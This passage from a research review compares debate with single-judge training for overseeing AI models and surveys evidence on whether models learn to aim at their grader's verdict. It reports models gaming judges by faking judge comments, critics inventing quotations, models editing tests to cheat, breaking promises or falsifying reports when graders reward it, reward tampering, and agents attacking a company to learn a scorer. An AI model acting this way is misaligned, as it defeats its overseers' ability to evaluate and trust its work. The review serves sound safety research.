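Suppose a true answer depends on all 64 bottom claims, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The judge then has a 47% chance of rejecting at least one of them, which would make the full process reject the true answer. Debate reaches the same wrong result if a dishonest opponent knows the judge well enough to go straight to a misjudged claim.

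Buhl and colleagues therefore ask separately whether debate matches the full process and whether that process finds the truth. A mathematical proof might answer the first question, but the second requires evidence about people. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, though the results might not carry over to subjects where the answers aren't known. If a trained model replaces the human judge, developers also need evidence that it judges as people would.

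Ordinary reinforcement learning may lead to different mistakes than debate, even with the same judge. A judge who sees only the final answer may be misled by its style and never see the claim that would have confused them in a debate.

#### Full convergence

Early in training, the debaters may not yet know how to criticize each other. In that case, the judge has little evidence beyond the two opening answers, so debate works much like reinforcement learning against an unaided judge. Consistent with this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that debate's key benefit emerges over the course of training.

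Debaters can also lose skills they have learned. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that debate requires reinforcement learning over several turns in a game with an extremely complex strategy space.

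A score that has stopped rising shows at most that training no longer finds small improvements for either debater. Buhl and colleagues call this a local equilibrium, and a very different strategy might still win more often. Individual debates can also fail to settle. If the judge changes sides after every statement, including the last, the verdict may depend on who speaks last. Developers can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate.

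In practice, amplification never quite reaches HCH, its ideal limit, and Hubinger notes that two training methods with the same limit can still produce quite different behavior after a finite amount of training.

#### Enough exploration

Even without exploration hacking, training can miss a strong objection by chance. If a debater tries the decisive objection in an average of one in 1,000 debates, it has a 90% chance of not appearing in the next 100.

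Amplification by imitation depends less on this kind of luck, because the expert and the copies write out the target answer. But it can't teach ideas they wouldn't think of.

Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, to check whether the model in training has missed better answers. The gain from keeping the best answer gives a rough minimum for what the model in training should have been able to discover. But they warn that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

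#### Honest answers that can be found and defended

The methods also differ in how they treat knowledge that a model can't explain, such as a sense of which research projects will succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the model's choices once the results came in. An overseer, an amplified expert or a debate judge would need a reason to trust the choices in advance. Waiting for the results could take years, and basing approval on them would bring back the risks of ordinary reinforcement learning. Buhl and colleagues worry that turning such knowledge into step-by-step arguments could require very large argument trees. Debate might then teach the model to give a worse answer that is easier to defend.

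An honest opponent can also lack the information needed to expose a lie. One participant in the 2018 discussion described a debater who runs a long computation before the debate and then lies about the result. An opponent who hasn't run the same computation can't check the claim in time. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its statements. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

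For questions that a debate can't settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Suppose the question is who would win a long game with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says 100 moves won't be enough. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be answered. Otherwise, Alice's answer stands. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a confident answer to a question that was too hard, because the opponent might be unable to show that the question was too hard.

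## What have experiments found when debate and single-judge training are compared?

A critic can help a weak judge by pointing out real mistakes, or mislead it by inventing them. Theory can't settle which effect is stronger when the critic and the answering model are both trained hard to win. Some experiments only test whether a judge labels answers more accurately after reading a debate. Others train the answering model on the judge's verdicts and measure whether its answers improve. The second kind is a harder test, because training rewards both models for finding the judge's weaknesses.

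### Early results

In many experiments from 2023 and 2024, a judge answered questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. The usual baseline was *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer and the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger AI debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues added math, coding and logic tasks and found that debate's advantage over a judge working alone depended on the task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained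 a model to debate through self-play, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't show that debate would beat ordinary training against a judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Debate kept its advantage when his team used a better-calibrated judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reports that consultancy was significantly worse at encouraging truthful answers than a similar setup in which the judge couldn't question the model.

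### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison on competition-style math problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

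One model played both Alice, who wrote the solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge read the exchange and gave eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight accepted it, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The single-judge baseline worked the same way without Bob. Another run rewarded Alice according to an answer key. That run gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. The other runs used the key only to measure accuracy.

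| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. But the researchers needed the key to find these peaks. On a task without one, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so accuracy after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy leveled off near its peak when she trained with Bob, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising.

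The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $b$ and $d$ count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.73. If Alice's errors become more convincing and the judge accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.34, although 79% of its labels are still correct. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

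Without Bob, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of her answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Liu and colleagues' policy had fooled its judge with similar tricks.

A trick for convincing the judge works on almost any question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the answer-key run did much worse on new problems than on those it had practiced. The single-judge run showed a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, so even a few exploitable problems could have a wide effect.

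In the debate runs, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won him a majority of votes. In one version, where Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, he conceded often at first but rarely by the end, because his reward depended only on Alice losing.

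To check for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had warned about, the researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%, with no clear cycles.

The difference in peak accuracy comes from four debate runs with slightly different settings and three single-judge runs. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but the researchers acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also changed Alice more slowly, since its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was a quarter of the single-judge baseline's, and only half of each batch trained her solutions. Some of debate's apparent protection could therefore be a delay caused by slower training. A single-judge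 run with equally small updates would show how much.

### Weaker judges and longer debates

To test how far debate can make up for a poor judge, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding Bob's critique slowed the exploitation, and letting Alice respond to it slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge, the critique and the rebuttal worked almost as well as training with the normal judge and the critique alone. With the normal judge, adding the rebuttal did not help.

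The debates that produced this better training signal were of poor quality. When Bob had the last word, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters and accused him of misconduct when she could reply. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read her rebuttal. The extra turn also cut the share of training spent on her first answer from half to a third, so slower training may again explain part of the result.

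In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training against the judge overrode this instruction with or without Bob, and her peak accuracy was close to normal. The judge was again more robust with Bob. This is a mild test, because a model may drop an instruction more easily than a learned habit of deception.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob, the critic, sees Alice's solution before he speaks, so he can tailor his attack to it, while Alice has to anticipate his objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favored long text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They think that without some restriction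 on the players, debate training will probably lead them to exploit the judge by default.

Another experiment suggests that Bob can assess Alice's answers better than he can convince the judge of his assessments. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. When they rewarded him for labeling her answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy for Bob to learn from, or the judge may revise them too rarely.

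Simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it score each one separately. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Debates that allowed a draw or used an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone.

Debate also takes more computation than single-judge training, because it needs more training steps to reach peak performance and each step must train both roles. When one model does both, learning to criticize may interfere with learning to solve problems, but using separate models would double the memory needed for the weights.

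### A concurrent study with a hacked judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with an openly released Qwen3 model as the policy and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the main judge. Accuracy rose in every run. With this judge, training with debate worked better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with the answer key, as in DeepMind's experiment. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

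Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the update compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.65, so right answers earn 0.25 more than average and wrong ones 0.25 less. If a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rates to 20% and 5%, the signal is weaker, but right answers still earn 0.075 more than average.

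| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the policy at the start | Mostly solved by the policy unless researchers limited its reasoning |
| Policy's reasoning | No special limit reported | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words |
| Who speaks last | Bob, or Alice in the longer version | The critic |
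| Evidence | Four debate runs, three single-judge runs | One random seed per setup |
| Judge during debate training | Stayed accurate for much longer | Rejected more and more right answers |

Brown-Cohen and Kenton emphasize the difference in difficulty. Wells and colleagues had to weaken their policy because it could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well. The length of the critiques may matter even more, because DeepMind's critic also dominated the debate when its critiques had no length limit. Having the last word can't be a sufficient explanation, since Bob also had it in DeepMind's main experiment.

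In each study, a critic with few restrictions exploited a weak judge. The policy's accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's early runs but kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues. Accuracy never declined in the Wells single-judge baseline either, so that experiment couldn't test whether debate prevents a decline.

### When a critic improves the judge's labels

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict when a critic would help, without training any models. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic from the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge labeled the answer right or wrong. The baseline omitted the critic. No model had to defend an answer it judged wrong, which makes this a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic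 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". A label's F1 combines the share of answers given that label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer would be 75% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The table's last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer itself instead of summarizing what others had said, in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

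| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic (%) | Judge checks, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82 | 31 |
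| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 | 53 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and the share of right answers it rejected changed little. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards them. The first pairing's gain depended partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points when they were simpler.

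Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must label answers better than the judge does after seeing only the answer, a difference they call the *critic-judge gap*. Second, the judge must check the critic's objections rather than just summarize them. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic took part.

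All the strong models were better at judging answers than at producing them, including those in the two unsuccessful pairings, so this gap isn't enough to make debate succeed. Swamy and colleagues used this kind of gap to explain why a separate reward model can help, but a critic has to offer something beyond what the judge can already see.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the data can't separate their effects. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Comments on their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* raise the concern that a critic from the same model family may share the judge's blind spots, and all five pairings used models from a single developer's family.

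In the successful pairings, the judge's final labels were about as accurate as the critic's own, so the judge could have done nearly as well by copying the critic. Copying works only while the critic's output matches its own assessment. DeepMind's critic, Bob, learned to attack almost everything, so an objection alone carried little information.

This difference may also explain the conflicting results about rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that removing them hardly changed the verdicts, while DeepMind found that a rebuttal helped a weak judge during training. Untrained critics seldom made up objections and more often missed errors, so rebuttals had little to correct. A critic trained to win against a weak judge gives the other side much more to answer.

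There is some evidence that better labels can lead to a better trained model, though they don't guarantee one. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) had two expert models argue only for answers they believed and a third model judge between them. This beat single-expert baselines on six tasks, and the judge's verdicts were also useful for fine-tuning the experts.

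### Imitating training with best-of-n sampling

Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, used best-of-n sampling as a cheap stand-in for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge gave each pair a score $J(a, c)$, its estimated probability that the solution $a$ was right after reading the critique $c$. At full strength, the critic would choose the most damaging critique of every solution, and the solver would choose the solution that survived best:

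$$\max_a\, \min_c\, J(a, c).$$

Suppose the judge alone scores a correct solution 0.7 and a polished wrong one 0.8, so the solver submits the wrong one. If the best critique of each lowers the correct solution's score to 0.6 and the wrong one's to 0.3, the solver submits the correct one instead. The researchers could vary how many solutions and critiques each side chose from, which let them measure the effect of optimizing either side.

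The experiments used 28 problems from programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this decline and reduced exploitation of the judge on proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. On programming and puzzles, a full debate was more effective than giving the solver an equal amount of extra text to think with, but on proofs it was less effective.

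In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, choosing the most damaging of several critiques made almost no difference to accuracy compared with an ordinary critique. This conflicts with DeepMind's finding that untrained critics didn't help. Best-of-n sampling treats each problem separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on many problems, such as impersonating the judge. A policy trained for a long time can discover such tricks and also learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a benefit from optimizing the critic, because its estimates were noisy and the solver may not have faced enough pressure to exploit the ordinary critiques.

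### Letting an outside check settle the objection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, removed the critic's opportunity to persuade anyone. Their critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An external tool then checks that point. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1. The generator $\pi^g$ and critic $\pi^c$ therefore play the game

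$$\max_{\pi^g}\, \min_{\pi^c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, c)\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ passes the check $c$. A perfect critic would always find a flaw if one existed, so the generator would have to write answers with no flaws at all.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model. Factual precision is the share of claims that are correct according to Wikipedia.

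| Training | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | None |
| Reward model | 0.723 | None |
| Check every claim | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's claim | 0.889 | 76,800 |

In programming, *RLAC* reports that training with a critic produced the highest average scores for two starting models, raising one from 50.8 to 53.2 and the other from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests raised them to 52.3 and 55.9. Training against a reward model lowered the first model's score to 49.1 and raised the second's to 55.3. The critic method ran about 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed set.

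These savings support Christiano's view that debate helps because a critic can direct attention to the likely error. They don't show that debate works with a judge that can be fooled. When the researchers replaced the tool's results with random ones, factual precision fell slightly below the untrained model's.

The *RLAC* experiments also compared a trained critic with a fixed one. On biographies by a smaller model, the fixed critic led to slightly higher factual precision, 0.825 against 0.817, but partly because the generator included fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6. On HumanEval, a programming test, the generator scored 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one. That gap is only about two problems, but it is supported by how often the critics' tests exposed real errors. That share fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds for the fixed critic,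 while it stayed above 39% for the trained one.

A trained critic is therefore harder to evade, but it needs something that keeps its criticisms accurate or limits what it gains from false ones. In *RLAC*, the external tool does this, and in DeepMind's experiment a word limit helped. More elaborate rules may not be enough. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models on prover-estimator games, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, even though the game's ideal equilibrium rewards better behavior.

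### Comparisons nobody has made

The direct training comparisons by DeepMind and by Wells and colleagues use math problems with known answers, where debate is least needed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success on essays or research plans with a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. But Liu and colleagues' policy fooled such a judge, so people would also have to read the answers.

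DeepMind compared debate with a frozen judge, but developers can also update a reward model during training or change how a judge works. In Zhou's remedy, the judge commits to its own solution first. This might work as well as debate on problems that the judge can solve, and it needs no second player. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, so trying the remedy with that judge would be a good way to test where this simpler method stops working and a critic becomes worth adding.

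It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from opposition. A helper that summarized the solution or checked its calculations would also add text and computation, even if it weren't rewarded for defeating the solution. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) includes a related control, in which a model judges its own answer and then tries again without an opponent. But the rewards in that experiment come from an answer key, so it can't show whether opposition protects a learned judge.

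No published experiment appears to train the same model by amplification and by debate. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification only with training on correct answers, and recent proof-checking systems use parts of amplification without a debate baseline. The theoretical arguments about which method is better at finding hidden errors or handling many weak pieces of evidence have therefore not been tested directly.

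## Does a system trained against an evaluator come to aim at the evaluator's verdict?

Training against an evaluator makes a model more likely to do whatever earned high scores, but the model doesn't necessarily act in order to score well. Training may simply give it useful habits, such as checking its arithmetic. The model may also learn to predict what the evaluator will mark down. And it may aim at the score, which means choosing whichever action it expects the evaluator to score highest, even when the developers or users want something else. A model can predict scores without aiming at them, just as a student can know what an examiner likes and still write what she believes.

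### The case that reward shapes behavior without becoming the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce "reward optimizers" by default. He uses the term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing it without reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward, but Turner argues that this description tells us little about what the trained agent will pursue.

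In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing trash and cans, so each update strengthens its routines for finding trash and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If the robot plans mainly to clear trash, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

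Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for policies with high reward, so it should end with policies that pursue reward. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors "reach the goal" and "reach red things" as strongly as "get reward".

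Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the learner to try every action. Turner points out that, by the same reasoning, a learning algorithm could make anyone a drug addict, even if the drug were on the other side of the world. A robot that never presses its reward button won't learn to press it, just as people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

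The essay covers methods such as PPO but leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is serious because a language model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning, whereas Turner's robot starts with no knowledge of reward. The model may reason about the grader in some of its first attempts, and if those attempts score well, training strengthens that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

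### The case that capable models will track the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues expect models to aim more at the grader's verdict as training grows. Their reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training environment, while a habit such as writing short functions helps in only some. Turner's essay concedes part of this argument, saying that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce reward-directed thinking on all of them but reinforce each task-specific habit only on its own task.

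Grading mistakes also favor models that aim at the grader's verdict. Suppose a grader rewards what the developers want on 95 of 100 tasks and rewards an error on the other five. A model that always does what the developers want scores 95, while one that does whatever the grader rewards scores 100. Adding more accurately graded tasks doesn't close this gap, because both models get full marks on them.

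A model that tracks the grader may treat approval as an end in itself, or it may have some other goal and seek approval to stop training from changing that goal. Højmark and colleagues call both kinds of model "reward-seeking". They behave alike under supervision, but the second kind has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect it. At the extreme, a model could engage in *reward tampering*, which is interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the program that computes it.

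The two views predict different behavior once the grader and the developers disagree:

| Situation | Model with habits shaped by the score | Model that aims at the score |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards what the developers want | Does what the developers want | Does the same |
| The model learns that the grader rewards something else | Carries on as before | Switches to what the grader rewards |
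| A high score is available without doing the task | Does the task | Takes the score |
| Nobody is grading | Carries on as before | May do anything |

Most reward hacking doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program may have learned a narrow trick that worked in training, without a general concern for reward. Reward tampering is closer to what Turner meant, and the evidence on it has so far supported him. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tried to lead Anthropic's Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But later models may behave differently, and a model can aim at a grader's verdict without tampering with the grader.

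### When the evaluator stays on after training

If developers use an evaluator only in training, it affects the finished model only through the habits the model learned, including any that came from the evaluator's errors. Some systems keep the evaluator and use it every time they act, as best-of-n sampling and AlphaZero's search do. These systems are built to select outputs that the evaluator rates highly, even if the model proposing those outputs does not aim for a good verdict.

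Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between systems that plan with an evaluator and policies that simply act. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, cites the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. That objection is easiest to defend for systems that plan, while Turner's argument is strongest for policies that simply act.

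Sampling more answers at run time also makes the program more likely to pick one that the evaluator overrates. In the earlier example of an evaluator that overrated one phrase, the policy didn't have to learn the phrase, because it appeared by chance in an answer and the program picked that answer. Developers can fix this by sampling fewer answers or replacing the evaluator, whereas a habit the policy learned in training takes more training to remove.

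Turner objects more strongly to agents that are themselves motivated to find highly rated plans. He imagines two children, one who cares about working hard at school and one who cares about his mother's judgment that he works hard. Both may study, but only the second gains anything by fooling her, and he finds more ways to do it as he gets better at planning. Turner applies the objection to Christiano's approval-directed agents and some forms of amplification, though he expects less trouble when the agent chooses from a small set of actions. The objection also partly applies to MONA, which leaves an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

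Turner would rather train the agent to care about the work itself. He doesn't object to an agent that thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best, because such an agent isn't searching for plans that would fool its own judgment. But developers still need an evaluator to check whether training made the agent care about the right thing or something slightly different, although his proposal changes what that evaluator has to withstand.

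### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious test is to tell a model that its grader will reward one thing and its users want another, then see which it chooses. But a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model chose what the users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what each party prefers but not how AI models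 behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

The documents had to put two parties in conflict. In early trials that mentioned only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Let $p$ be how often the model uses a certain coding style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

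$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that model, which had started out favoring the grader.

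They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed little. The tendency to side with the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

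In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the reported rates.

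| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing (%) | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

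These results are hard to explain if the late snapshot had only habits, because its behavior depended on what it believed about the grader. But they don't show that it meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because none of the tests made it choose between a high score and a finished task. In the promise test, satisfying the grader meant finishing the task, and in the style tests the program could work either way.

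Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

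The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval from one that uses it to protect another goal. It also assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't check this broadly. A future model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and then hide its preferences.

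### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs that a model is thinking about the grader, both in its reasoning and in its internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which never appears in the text the model writes. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never mentioned it.

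Suppressing Fable 5's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model was using that representation. This doesn't show whether the model would favor the grader's verdict or the intended task if the two conflicted, because thinking about the grader can also help a model work out what an unclear task requires. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity toward automated grading makes its behavior worse. But steering shows the effects a representation can have, which may differ from its effects in ordinary use.

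Behavior outside controlled tests is even harder to interpret. After OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents seem to have been pursuing a verdict, but their behavior doesn't show whether they valued a passing score for its own sake.

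### From reward hacking to wider misbehavior

If a model learns to put the grader's approval above the task, the effects may spread well beyond the tasks where it learned this. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found that rewarding unintended behavior can lead to misaligned behavior in other settings. Højmark and colleagues think this happens because the model starts to treat approval as a target separate from doing the task. But the model could instead have become more willing to break rules in general, which wouldn't require it to care about reward.

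One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means defying them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this reduces the wider misbehavior but can leave some of it. Putting the permission in training documents seems to help less. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Jose and Stastny that documents calling reward hacking acceptable don't prevent wider misalignment once a model learns to hack.

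Khursheed and colleagues tried giving the model good values first. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation", using documents, example answers and an AI judge that rewarded compliance. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating and evaluated it on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

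Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks that didn't resemble the programming problems. Turner had suggested that an agent with established values would avoid rewards that might change them. To do so, the agent must foresee the change, and these models may not have. After the earlier training, monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's.
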